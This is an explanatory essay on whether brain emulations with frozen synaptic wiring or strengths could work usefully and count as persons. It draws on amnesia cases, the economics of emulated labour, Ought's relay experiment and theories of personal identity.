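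During an attack, people know who they are and recognise their families. They can reason and hold a conversation, and some have driven a car or played music. But they repeat the same few questions every few minutes, usually about the date or how they came to be where they are. Afterwards their memory works again, but they never remember most of the attack.

In *Sudden Amnesia Showed Me the Self Is a Convenient Fiction*, the philosopher Hales (2021) recounts an episode that fits this pattern. He asked his wife why she was driving so fast, and she said she was taking him to hospital. When she told him to put on a mask, he asked why, and she had to tell him about the COVID-19 pandemic. Each question made sense as a response to what she had just said. He had evidently lost some earlier memories as well, since he didn't know about the pandemic.

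*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, by djbinder, forecasts that a frozen emulation would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Attacks of transient global amnesia are a useful check on this forecast. Someone talking to a person having an attack would probably notice the problem within minutes, when the person repeated a question, but the person would still be making sense hours later. So the forecast is about right for how long an emulation with frozen connection strengths could hide its condition, but probably much too short for how long it could think sensibly about whatever was in front of it.

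That conclusion depends on an imperfect match between amnesia and a frozen emulation. During an attack, the rest of the brain can presumably still change, and the hippocampus is probably malfunctioning rather than merely failing to store memories. Brain scans a day or two later often show tiny spots in the hippocampus that later disappear. Such a malfunction could explain why people temporarily lose memories of months or years of their past. An emulation with a working hippocampus would not lose those memories.

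An emulated volunteer would have another advantage over someone in an attack, who doesn't know what is happening and may be frightened. The volunteer would have known about the freeze before the scan, so the emulation would remember the explanation. It could wake up expecting to forget, as Angie learned to expect after her injury. It would still need a clock and a note to find out how long it had been running.

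### Sedatives and anaesthetics

Doctors often give midazolam before an uncomfortable procedure, partly because patients tend not to remember the procedure. At a light dose, people can still answer questions and follow instructions. The drug has little effect on what they learned before the injection, so on this point it resembles frozen connection strengths more closely than transient global amnesia does. Researchers can also compare the same person on midazolam and on a saltwater placebo, which they could not do with H.M.

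Heekyeong Park, Lynne Reder and colleagues did this in 2004 with a task in which people searched for a target among other shapes, and some arrangements of the shapes were repeated. After saline, people found the target faster in repeated arrangements than in new ones, usually without realising they had seen them before. After midazolam, they still got faster at the task overall, but they were no faster in repeated arrangements than in new ones.

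The general improvement means that some learning continued, so midazolam had not frozen the whole brain. Midazolam also makes people drowsy, because it strengthens the brain's main inhibitory signals, and they may hardly have noticed some of what they later fail to remember. Like ketamine, it changes how the brain works at the time as well as what it stores, so a sedated patient's slowness is no evidence that an emulation would be slow.

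*Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* reports that general anaesthesia with propofol can weaken memories formed before the injection, perhaps as far back as 30 to 60 minutes. People who received it longer after learning remembered normally, which suggests how long a memory takes to settle. If whatever happens to a brain just before a scan has the same effect, the emulation would start with its last hour of memories only partly stored. An emulation with frozen wiring might finish storing them, but one with frozen connection strengths could not strengthen them, however often it went over them.

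### The man who remembers for 90 minutes

One patient seems to get further in forming each new memory than H.M. did, but still loses it. His doctors call him WO, and journalists call him William. In 2005, at 38, he went to the dentist for a root canal. He told the BBC that he remembered getting into the chair and being injected with the local anaesthetic. Gerald Burgess, the psychologist who treated him, said in Dental Products Report's *Man's (un)forgettable dental visit results in bizarre amnesia* that William knows who he is and remembers his life up to the procedure. Since the procedure, William has kept new memories for only about 90 minutes.

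In *Profound anterograde amnesia following routine anaesthetic and dental procedure*, Burgess and Chadalavada (2015) found no structural change in his brain and no psychological explanation. The only obvious clue was a long spell during the procedure that resembled a faint. They compared him with four similar patients from earlier publications. All five were still intelligent and could retain new information for much longer than working memory lasts, but they forgot it completely within hours or days. The 90 minutes is therefore one man's limit, and others with a similar condition may remember things for longer.

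Unlike H.M., these patients also lost what they had unconsciously learned. That makes them more like a brain whose wiring is frozen everywhere, with no region left that can learn a skill. Burgess and Chadalavada suggest that the early stages of consolidation still work but the later ones fail. One possible reason, according to IFLScience's *Meet Man Whose Memory Lasts 90 Minutes*, is that WO cannot make the proteins needed to restructure his synapses, a process that takes about as long as his memories last.

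If that were right, WO would be the nearest human equivalent of an emulation with frozen wiring. He would learn by changing the strength of his synapses, then forget because the new structure never formed. This would suggest that such an emulation would struggle to work a full day. But the explanation is a guess, based mainly on the match in timing. A general failure to make protein would impair far more than his memory, since rats given anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, in the motor cortex lost part of their existing control over their limbs. The explanation therefore requires a much narrower fault, and nobody has identified one.

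The cause could also be psychological. Burgess and Chadalavada had reasons to reject this, and IFLScience notes that WO was emotionally stable and had not been through a traumatic event. Yet doctors see amnesia in people whose brains look normal, and it takes several forms. *Episodic Autobiographical Memory Impairment and Differences in Pronoun Use*, a study of such patients, describes a 42-year-old man whose memory trouble began a few days after a general anaesthetic. He lost his past and part of his identity, but he could relearn events from his life. A 40-year-old roofer in the same study mainly had trouble with new memories. His trouble started when he passed out while playing video games, during a period when he was moving house after a separation. Doctors found no neurological cause. In *Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia*, a 27-year-old businessman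 woke up not knowing who he was during a stressful period at work, but he could still store new memories normally.

Some of these cases are hard to interpret. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* (Gunasekara, Chida and colleagues, 2020) describes a man with normal scans who forgot his breakfast within an hour and did not recognise his own face in the mirror. He said he was a psychiatrist, and he could draw and label a diagram of the brain, but the hospital had nobody who could confirm his history. His doctors had to consider that he might be faking. WO's case is much better documented, and he kept his identity, unlike most of these patients. But a normal scan cannot show that his problem lies in consolidation.

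Even if it does, an emulation need not share WO's limit, because an emulated synapse can keep its strength without new protein. With frozen wiring and a sound set of rules, an emulation that learned a colleague's name at 9 a.m. could still know it at noon, by which time WO would have forgotten it.

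## What work could copies with frozen wiring do?

Copies with frozen wiring could probably do any job that the original person already knew how to do and that ends within a day. They might also hold a job for weeks, though how well is uncertain. Copies with frozen synaptic strengths would lose track of new information within minutes, so they could only do short tasks, or long ones divided into short pieces. It is less clear that anyone would hire either kind, because an hour of emulated work may cost far more than an hour of a person's or an AI model's work.

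### Copies made for one task

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines an economy that depends on the work of emulated people, or ems. An employer trains one em for a job and then copies it, perhaps a million times. The copies compete for work, so nearly all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the computers that run the ems.

Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. An em makes them at the start of the working day, and they end or retire by the day's close. Many of their tasks take about an hour of the em's own time, and Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, mentions spurs that last a couple of hours.

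Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Eliminating rest could account for all of that saving. An em that works 12 hours a day and rests for 12 needs two hours of computer time for every hour of work, and one that works eight hours a day needs three. A spur that ends with its shift needs only one, but the employer loses whatever it learned during the task.

Hanson's ems are usually most productive at a subjective age of 50 or more. After that their minds slowly become less flexible, and within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ems and have to retire. Hanson attributes this decline to how much they have learned, not to frozen wiring, because he thinks any complex system becomes rigid as it adapts to particular circumstances. He assumes that ems learn normally, which is why an employer can train them and why discarding a spur's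 experience loses something useful.

People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, writes that an employer could therefore save an emulation regularly, find the saved state in which it worked best, and start every short task with a fresh copy of that state. The employer would delete each copy when its task was done and use the computer for the next copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so.

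For longer jobs, Shulman's emulation would first learn what the job required. The employer would then save it again and copy the new version. So Shulman also assumes normal learning, and this plan would fail without it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide to the book, he expects that employers will often find it convenient to copy an emulation and turn it off later, and that very short lives may suit some uses. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom (2014) adds that owners could use the digital equivalent of drugs to put workers in whichever mood got the most work done, which might be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom does not suggest freezing the workers' wiring, and nothing in his scenario requires it.

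None of these writers proposes frozen wiring, but it would do little to limit copies doing the short jobs they describe. In mice, extra spines appear within an hour of practice but probably take days to start carrying signals. A spur that ran for one workday would end before its new spines could do much, so it would lose almost nothing by being unable to grow them. Freezing the strengths of existing connections would matter much sooner, because even an hour's task may require the worker to remember how it began.

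### Workers that never change

Some employers might want a worker that stays the same. Shulman points out that they could test a saved emulation exhaustively, put copies of it in staged situations, and watch its software directly to learn where its loyalties lay. Every new copy would start with the same loyalties. Experience might change them, but the employer could replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. Shulman imagines a government using this method to staff an army or police force without "ideological drift".

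Forgetting can be useful too. Shulman suggests that two countries that distrust each other could let in teams of emulated inspectors who regularly returned to an earlier saved state. The inspectors could report treaty violations but could not take other secrets home. Hanson similarly suggests that police could use spurs, which are short-lived copies, to read private files and report only the crimes they found.

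These employers only need to reset the worker to an earlier state. A reset undoes every change at once, and the worker can still learn during the shift. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford to save a copy every five subjective minutes, so resets could be frequent.

A freeze would be useful only if the employer worried about the emulation changing during a shift. Suppose a bank uses an emulation to assess loan applications. With normal learning, a run of dishonest applicants in the morning might make it more suspicious in the afternoon. Frozen wiring would not prevent this, because the morning's experience could still alter the strengths of existing synapses. Freezing those strengths too would prevent most of the change, though a bad mood might last for a while as a pattern of activity. The simplest solution would be to restart the emulation from the same saved state before each application,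 which would work with or without a freeze.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that relying on brief copies of a single em could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that do different jobs adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The em that is best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson expects employers to train a different em intensively for each limited range of tasks, then use copies of it for those tasks.

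Frozen connection strengths would make specialisation even harder, since no copy could adapt to anything after the scan. An employer would have to find a person who already had the right skills. If the job later changed, the original person could not retrain and be scanned again, because the usual way of scanning a brain destroys it.

### Which jobs would suffer most

How much less useful frozen wiring makes a copy to an employer depends on what the job requires beyond the skills the worker had when scanned.

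| What the job needs | Examples | With frozen strengths | With frozen wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing skill | Reading an X-ray, translating a page, checking a clause in a contract | Probably possible | Possible |
| Memory of the day | Preparing for an afternoon hearing, finding a fault in a long program, running a hospital ward for a shift | Possible only with constant notes | Probably possible |
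| Months of learning | Managing a team, doing research in an unfamiliar field, entering a new profession | Not possible | Uncertain, but easier in the worker's own field |

These are inferences from the evidence on memory and skill, since no emulated worker exists to test. They are safest for the first group of jobs, where everything the worker needs is either in long-term memory or on the desk. An emulated radiologist could read an X-ray, write the report and start on the next patient without remembering the last.

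A job can also move from one group to another. A tax adviser can rely on existing skill until the government changes the rules. A programmer may need ten minutes to correct a typing error but several months to understand a large system well enough to redesign it. An employer using copies with frozen strengths would therefore have to assess the tasks within each job, and someone who can form lasting memories would have to assign them.

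Running a copy faster would not make up for a poor memory. Hanson's typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so it lives through about 2.7 years in a day. According to Reason, an em with years to think about a problem will always beat a human who has one day. That is plausible if the em can build on what it learned last month. With frozen strengths, the same 2.7 years would be more like 144,000 separate ten-minute sessions, connected only by notes.

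### Handing over to the next copy

The time spent writing and reading notes can add up quickly. Suppose an employer starts the same saved copy every morning and runs it for eight hours. The copy has frozen wiring and can remember events during the day, but the next morning's copy will know nothing about them. If the first day's copy spends its last half hour writing notes, it has 7.5 of its 8 hours, or 94%, left for its real work.

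The second copy has to read those notes before it can start. If each day's work adds five minutes of reading, the time left for work on day n, in minutes, is

480 − 30 − 5(n − 1)

Each copy has eight hours and needs half an hour of that for writing. Reading takes longer each day, leaving 445 minutes for work on day 2 and 300 on day 31. After 90 days, there would be no time left for work. By then the copies would have done about 341 hours of work, while one worker who remembered everything could have done 720.

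Five minutes a day is only an illustration. The radiologist's notes might never grow, because each patient's X-ray has little to do with the next. On a project where every decision depends on earlier ones, five minutes might be far too little.

The employer could limit the reading to an hour. The notes would reach that limit after 12 days, and from then on each copy could work for 81% of its time. But for every five minutes of new notes, somebody would have to cut five minutes of old ones without knowing which a later copy would need. A searchable record would help, since the copy would not have to read all of it, but the copy would still have to know what to look for. It might not think to search for a mistake it didn't remember making.

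A better solution for a copy with frozen wiring is to save it each evening and run that version the next day, instead of always starting from the same state. Shulman suggests this for jobs that need learning. The strengths of the copy's synapses would store its memories of the day, so it wouldn't need to read about what had happened. This would work until the lack of new connections began to affect its learning, and nobody knows how soon that would happen.

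Copies with frozen strengths do not have this option, because an evening save would contain no lasting trace of the day. They would also need notes during the day. If a copy worked in ten-minute stretches and spent two minutes of each reading its notes and one minute writing them, it would have 70% of its time left for work. If the notes grew until they took ten minutes to read, it would get nothing done.

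### Running researchers faster

Some people who worry about dangerous AI want researchers to have more time to work out how to make AI systems do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. One of the best-known hopes for emulation is that it could provide this time. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discusses uploading some of these researchers and running them faster than human speed. One commenter thought that a community of ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work could solve the problem. Another expected them to settle on a plausible solution that didn't work. Both assumed that the researchers would keep learning for the whole century.

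David Dalrymple, whose plan they were discussing, does not assume that uploads would learn normally. He expects them to be unable to form memories, which would make them like copies with frozen connection strengths. He sees this as a limitation and doesn't recommend it. He reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks such uploads would be useless for reducing those dangers. Dalrymple is unsure, and says the answer depends on whether Factored Cognition is true.

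Factored Cognition is the idea that people can solve complex problems by dividing them into small parts, each of which someone could solve without knowing about the rest. If it is true, a researcher who forgets everything after ten minutes could still contribute to years of research. Dalrymple strongly doubts it. He also doubts that uploads would be enough to save the world even if they could learn normally, which is partly why he no longer works on uploading.

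### Solving problems in ten-minute turns

Ought, a non-profit that studied Factored Cognition, tried a simple version of this with people. From September to November 2018, programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem.

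The first player had ten minutes to work on the problem, writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had not seen any of the work, took over both. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem. If one person could solve each problem in 90 minutes, that person would have solved 32 in the same time. This comparison is rough, because Ought did not give the problems to a matching group of people working alone. The volunteers were also new to the game and spread their effort across many problems. Only 25 of the problems had more than five people in the chain, so some of the others might have needed just a few more turns.

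Players spent much of their time reading. One described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and in a few cases needed the whole ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. Players made more progress when someone had left them a small job they could do without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some began to label their notes or cross out dead ends so that later players would know what to skip, and others spent their turns tidying up.

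Mistakes were also hard to find. The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours between them. One wrong line of code remained until the end and probably contributed to their failure. Nobody had enough time to both understand the program and check it. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by one in the eighth decimal place, which the website rejected.

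Copies of one person should find each other's notes easier to follow than these players did, because they would share the same training, habits and abbreviations. The programmer who invented the relay game expected it to go much more slowly if consecutive players had very different styles. The person being scanned could also choose a system beforehand and practise it until it became a habit that every copy would share.

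But copies would have the same blind spots. If one of them misread a line of code, the next 40 might well make the same mistake, while a group of different people is more likely to include someone who notices it. Copies with frozen strengths would also never get better at the relay. Ought's players might have improved with practice, which the researchers thought could change the result.

The kind of task probably matters more than who does it. The game's inventor guessed that building the visible part of an app in ten-minute turns would take less than twice as long as usual, because each step follows obviously from the last. Players who knew little French might be unable to translate a complicated sentence into natural French, however many turns they had, because each new player would have to start learning the language again.

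Ought stopped the relay and moved on to experiments in which people divided a problem into a tree of smaller questions and each person saw only one of them. The relay does not settle whether Factored Cognition is true, since the problems, the players or the software could have been at fault. But it does give some reason to doubt that an employer could cut an ordinary job into ten-minute pieces and expect copies with frozen strengths to finish it.

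### What an hour of emulated work would cost

djbinder, who doubted that a frozen emulation could behave plausibly for more than minutes, made a broader argument against emulated workers in 2026. One part of it is that they will arrive too late. djbinder expects AI that can match people generally within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but no human emulation by then. Even with superintelligent AI to help, engineers would still have to learn how neurons change, test the whole process on a mouse, and then scan a human brain. djbinder thinks this would take about six months if everything went right the first time, and more realistically over a year. AI would be doing the work already.

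The other part of the argument is about cost. djbinder estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, a type of chip widely used for AI. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

On the same chips, the emulation might run up to five times faster than a person, which would cut the price of an hour's work to $8,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so emulated work would be 40 to 200 times as expensive. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. A million copies of one worker, as in Hanson's book, would need 20 billion chips, about 500 times as many as djbinder expected the world to have at the end of 2026.

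The estimate assumes fairly detailed neurons, each with five compartments, and synapses that can still learn. It also assumes that the chips must keep the state of every synapse in fast memory, even those silent at the time. The number of chips needed therefore depends more on how much data each can hold than on how fast it can calculate.

djbinder estimates that the data for one emulation would take up 3 to 5 petabytes, but the central estimate of 20,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each provides only 1.6 petabytes. That estimate therefore seems to rely on compressing the data to between a third and a half of its size. Without compression, the emulation would cost between $75,000 and $125,000 an hour. djbinder's range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

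### Could a freeze make copies cheaper?

A freeze might reduce the cost for an employer running many copies of the same person. With normal learning, each copy soon develops its own wiring and synaptic strengths, which must be stored separately. Copies with frozen strengths would continue to share both, so they could all read from one stored set, much as an AI company can serve many users with one set of weights.

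Copies that shared memory would still be expensive to run. By djbinder's figures, an emulation needs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and an H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³, so the calculations alone would take roughly 4,500 to 15,000 chips. The central estimate is 20,000 chips, so sharing memory perfectly could cut the cost by 25% to 78%. In practice, each copy would still need its own record of short-term changes at its synapses. Copies with only their wiring frozen would save less, because they could share the map of connections but not the strengths of those connections.

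A commenter on the 2023 uploading dialogue tentatively guessed that continuous learning would multiply the computing an upload needs by five. The same commenter thought an upload would need 300,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, then a leading AI model. By these estimates, an upload without learning would still need 60,000 times as much.

Training a smaller network to imitate the emulation might save more money. Some estimates of the computing power needed to match what the brain does are several hundred to a thousand times lower than djbinder's figure for simulating its cells. If a smaller network needed only that much and the price fell in proportion, an hour would cost about $40 to $130, less than the professional's $200. djbinder suspects that the next few seconds of someone's behaviour might take little computing power to imitate, but is much less confident that this holds for how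 their memories and beliefs would develop over months. A worker who forgets everything after a short task would have little need for that longer-term development. However, the network might no longer be an emulation, since it could give the right answers without following the brain's steps.

Cheaper emulations would still have to compete with AI not designed to copy a brain. djbinder thinks they would lose, because a faithful copy has to do everything a brain does, and much of that has nothing to do with abstract thought. Hanson avoided this problem by assuming that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrived. That assumption looked more reasonable in 2016 than it does now that AI models do original mathematics. Bostrom also expects AI to replace emulations eventually, and accepts that AI might arrive first.

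### What would be left for emulations to do

One reply is that research is a better reason to build emulations than cheap labour. Schons argues that they would be valuable for studying disease and consciousness, because researchers could manipulate them as easily as any computer model while keeping the biological realism of a brain. For that purpose, $40,000 an hour might be acceptable compared with the cost of other experiments. Frozen copies could even be convenient, since researchers could start the same brain from the same state a hundred times and change one thing each time. Only studies of learning, or of diseases that affect it, would need copies that learn normally.

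The organiser of the uploading dialogue suggested that an upload might be safer than an AI model for important work, because it would start with human values. djbinder also disputes this, answering that researchers can see much more of what happens inside AI models and will have spent far more effort testing them. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Shulman's method of testing a saved state and using each copy only briefly would reduce that risk, but not the price.

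A few jobs need one particular person, and AI would have less of an advantage in those. Suppose an engineer who designed a dam has died, and 20 years later a crack appears that the drawings don't explain. The dam's owners might pay $40,000 for an hour with the engineer's emulation. They would ask about things the engineer knew before the scan, so even a copy with frozen connection strengths could probably answer, as long as someone else took notes.

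## Would a frozen emulation be a person, and the same person?

A frozen emulation would meet most of the conditions that philosophers have set for being a person, because most of them concern what someone can do at a given moment. It would have more trouble with things that take time, such as keeping a promise or getting over a loss. The trouble would be slight if only the wiring were frozen and severe if synaptic strengths were frozen too. Theories that base personal identity on memory imply that an emulation with frozen synaptic strengths would be more closely tied to the person who was scanned than to itself as it was the day before.

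All of this assumes that an emulation can have a mind, which some philosophers and neuroscientists deny. John Searle argued that a computer simulating a brain would not think, just as a computer simulating a rainstorm would not get anyone wet, because thinking depends on the physical powers of living brains. Supporters of integrated information theory, including Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, hold that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and that an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. David Chalmers and others reply that consciousness depends on the pattern of activity, so a faithful copy of that pattern would be conscious. If Searle or Tononi is right, neither a frozen emulation nor one that learns normally is a person.

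### What a person can do at a given moment

Daniel Dennett's 1976 essay *Conditions of Personhood* collects six conditions for being a person from other philosophers. Under these conditions, a person is rational, has beliefs and desires, is treated as a person by others, can treat others that way in return, uses language, and is conscious of itself in a special way. Dennett thought the later conditions depend on the earlier ones, so that something must be able to reciprocate, for instance, before it can use language.

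Rationality and belief depend only on what a person can do at present, although a rational person also changes their mind when the evidence changes. If someone tells an emulation with frozen connection strengths that a bridge is closed, it can plan another route, but an hour later it may forget and set off for the bridge again. That looks more like ignorance than irrationality. H.M. reasoned well about who had packed his suitcase, although he had forgotten the events involved.

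Other people would decide whether to treat the emulation as a person. Within a conversation, the emulation could reciprocate by being considerate, taking offence or apologising, but it could not be grateful next week for a kindness today. It could also use language, which works within seconds. None of these conditions gives much reason to exclude even an emulation with frozen strengths, and one with only its wiring frozen could remember the kindness later.

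Dennett's account of the special kind of self-consciousness drew on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. He described two drug addicts with equally strong cravings, one who wants not to act on his craving and another who does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called the second addict a "wanton" and said that only someone who cares which desire moves them to act is a person.

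An emulation of the unwilling addict would still be unwilling with every synapse frozen. It could notice the craving, want to be rid of it, and perhaps refuse the drug on a given day. But it could never recover, because its frozen synapses would keep the craving as strong after a thousand refusals as after one. It would still meet Frankfurt's condition for being a person, which requires only siding with one of the conflicting desires over the other.

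Frankfurt later set a stricter condition in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), where he argued that caring about something, unlike wanting it, has to last. Someone who cared for only a moment would be no different from someone acting on impulse. An emulated father with frozen synaptic strengths seems to meet this condition easily, since his love for his daughter was in his synapses at the scan and would guide him whenever the model ran. But Frankfurt also thought that a person who cares connects the moments of their life and sees them as connected. The emulated father would still love his daughter at noon, but he would not know what he had done for her at ten. He also could not come to care about anyone he met after the scan.

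### A life without a story

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argues that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as a story that continues over time. They need not write the story down or think about it often, but they should be able to use it to explain what they are doing, and it has to fit the facts reasonably well.

An emulation with frozen connection strengths could not add to its life story after the scan. It could still explain why it became a doctor and why it agreed to the procedure. But the story would become less accurate each year, since the emulation would still believe its children were at school long after they had left. A note could correct the date and the children's ages, though it would read like news about someone else's family. If only the wiring were frozen, the strengths could still change and the emulation could keep adding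 to its story.

Galen Strawson replied to such views in *Against Narrativity* (2004), denying both that everyone experiences life as a story and that a good life requires it. Some people, whom he calls Episodic, have little sense that the self they are now was there in the distant past or will be there in the future. Strawson counts himself among them and sees nothing wrong with living this way.

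If Strawson is right, the lack of a continuing story does not disqualify the emulation. But his reply gives the emulation only limited support, because an Episodic person like Strawson still remembers yesterday's meeting and can act on what was said there, even though he doesn't feel that his past belongs to his present self. An emulation with frozen connection strengths would have no memory of the meeting at all.

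People with amnesia are better evidence. In *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012), the philosopher Carl Craver argued that people who cannot remember events from their lives can still have much of what philosophers expect of a self. In 2014, he and his colleagues added that such people are not "stuck in time". K.C., for instance, understood what the past and future are, and he would wait to get more money.

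In a 2016 study, Craver and other researchers also gave a standard set of moral dilemmas to people with amnesia from hippocampal damage. The amnesic people judged the dilemmas much as healthy people did. Like healthy people, they were more likely to refuse to harm one person to save several when they vividly imagined themselves in the scene. Moral judgment apparently does not depend on being able to relive one's own past.

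Craver's patients could still learn slowly, which weakens the comparison with an emulation whose connection strengths are frozen. K.C.'s description of himself matched his personality after the accident, so some part of his brain had registered the change in his personality. A frozen emulation could not update its self-description in this way, but it would have less need to, because its character would not change either. A self-description that was accurate at the scan would remain accurate, and only the emulation's beliefs about its circumstances would go out of date.

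Ben Platts-Mills, who has worked with amnesia survivors, thinks all of this puts too much weight on the brain. In *Memory involves the whole body. It's how the self defies amnesia* (2020), he describes personhood as belonging to the whole body and finds that survivors are most themselves in settings that support their physical habits. An emulated cook might therefore seem more like herself in a simulated kitchen, with hands and knives, than in a text conversation. This suggests that poorly chosen surroundings could make a frozen emulation look less of a person than it was.

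Schechtman has since moved in a similar direction. In *Staying Alive* (2014), she argues that a person is someone who lives a person's kind of life among other people, which includes babies and people with advanced dementia. On that view, an emulation's frozen wiring matters less than how other people relate to it. An emulation whose friends keep track of its history and bring it up to date might live a person's kind of life, while one that operators start and stop like a calculator might not, even if the two models were identical.

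### Is it the person who was scanned?

John Locke gave the classic memory theory of personal identity in 1694, in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He held that a person extends as far back as their consciousness does, so whoever can remember, from the inside, doing something is the person who did it.

By Locke's test, an emulation that remembers the original's wedding is the person who got married. With frozen connection strengths, though, it would not remember what it did an hour ago, so by the same test it would not be the person who did it. If it ran for 40 years and could remember new events for only ten minutes, it would live through about 2.1 million ten-minute stretches. During each one it would remember the original's life up to the scan, but it would almost never remember any other stretch.

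Thomas Reid found a difficulty in Locke's theory in the eighteenth century. In his example, an old general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the boy. Philosophers usually repair the theory by accepting a chain of overlapping memories in place of a direct memory.

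While an emulation with frozen synaptic strengths stays awake, a chain of memories can link it to its earlier self. At 10.05 it remembers 10.00, and at 10.10 it remembers 10.05. Stopping the computer would not break the chain if the operators saved the electrical activity and later resumed from it. A night's sleep would break it, because nothing would carry the evening's thoughts through to morning. After that, the emulation on Tuesday would be linked to the emulation on Monday only because both started from the same scan.

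Derek Parfit's version, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is easier for the emulation to satisfy because it counts other links besides memories. Two moments of a life are connected if an intention, belief, desire or character trait lasts from one to the other. Parfit called the connection strong if there are at least half as many of these direct links as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual person's life. He defined continuity as an overlapping chain of strong connections.

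An emulation with frozen synaptic strengths would lose each day's new memories and plans, but its old beliefs, tastes and habits would be more stable than any biological person's. It would probably pass Parfit's threshold for psychological connectedness from Monday to Tuesday, even with a night's sleep in between. How much this matters depends on whether Monday's self produced Tuesday's. In a continuous run it did, at least in that the same synaptic strengths carried over. After a reset, Tuesday's tastes come from the saved file, and nothing that happened on Monday affects them.

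The neuroscientist Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, gives a memory theory made for emulation. He divides the self into the "POVself", a person's point of view at a given moment, and the "MEMself", everything they have learned, including skills and ways of seeing as well as facts and events. He thinks the POVself contains very little, and almost nothing unique to one person. Two people standing in the same corner of a room have nearly the same view, and one person's happiness feels much like another's.

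Hayworth argues that the momentary self contains very little, and that the feeling of having a whole life present at every moment is an illusion, like the feeling of seeing sharply to the edges of the visual field. People feel it because they can recall almost any memory when they want it. Hayworth imagines having a stroke while hiking alone that destroys his ability to understand speech. He might not notice until he got home and his wife spoke to him. Similarly, Clive Wearing, who could not remember his past, seemed entirely normal in the middle of a piano piece.

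In a later talk, summarised by Wiley (2018) in *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction*, Hayworth applied this to breaks in consciousness. On Hayworth's account, the brain keeps a running account of the self and continually writes it into long-term memory. In his view, people feel that they have survived sleep or anaesthesia only because they wake up with those memories, and nothing else about survival needs explaining.

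On this view, an emulation that woke with the original's memories would have survived the scan as surely as a patient survives surgery, even if its connection strengths were frozen. But it could form no new long-term memories, so each time it slept it would wake as the person who had lain down to be scanned, and the person who had lived through that day would not have survived.

Hayworth's view also has an odd consequence for copies. He writes that two copies begin with the same MEMself and diverge as their experiences differ, with no definite point at which they become separate people. If their connection strengths were frozen, they would never diverge, so a million copies would remain one person by this standard. If only the wiring were frozen, they would diverge much as ordinary copies do.

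This result is a reason to doubt that memory is all that matters. Even if Hayworth is right that one person's toothache is much like another's, it matters a great deal to each of them which one has it. What makes someone distinctive may differ from what they have reason to care about. Hayworth partly accepts this, saying that science cannot settle which self to identify with and that he gives some weight to both.

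Others reject the memory theory altogether. Fight Aging!'s *The Slow Death of the Self* holds that a person is a pattern together with the matter that carries it, so a copy is someone else from the start. The post also raises the concern that ordinary forgetting slowly destroys the self, since the writer can reconstruct his younger self only by guesswork. Freezing connection strengths would stop this loss, which might appeal to anyone who shares the concern. If only the wiring were frozen, new learning could still overwrite the original's memories over a very long run, and the emulation might end up with few direct links to the person who was scanned.

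The panel in Wiley's event summary suggested allowing for a partial chance that identity survives, instead of calling each emulation a success or a failure. The idea of partial survival fits a frozen emulation well, because the emulation could have nearly all of what the original had on the day of the scan but little or none of what the original would have become.

### Blame, promises and consent

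Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that its main use is to assign praise and blame. He thought it unjust to punish someone for an act they could never be brought to remember. But he noted that courts punish people for what they did when drunk, even if they claim not to remember it, because no court can tell whether the claim is true.

Modern courts do not treat forgetting as an excuse in itself. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a prisoner who had killed a police officer in 1985 but could not remember it after several strokes. The Court ruled that the state could still execute him if he could rationally understand its reasons for doing so. An emulation with frozen connection strengths could understand this much. If it leaked a patient's records and somebody showed it the log an hour later, it could follow the accusation and perhaps recognise the motive,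 which it would still have.

In one way the emulation would deserve blame more than most people do, because it would remain exactly as likely to leak the records again. A man of 60 may have changed so much since he was 20 that blaming him for something he did then seems pointless. But blame could not improve the emulation. It might be sincerely ashamed in the morning and still do the same thing that afternoon. Much of the responsibility would then pass to whoever knew this and kept running it. An emulation with frozen wiring, however, could learn from the reprimand, so its colleagues could hold it responsible in the normal way.

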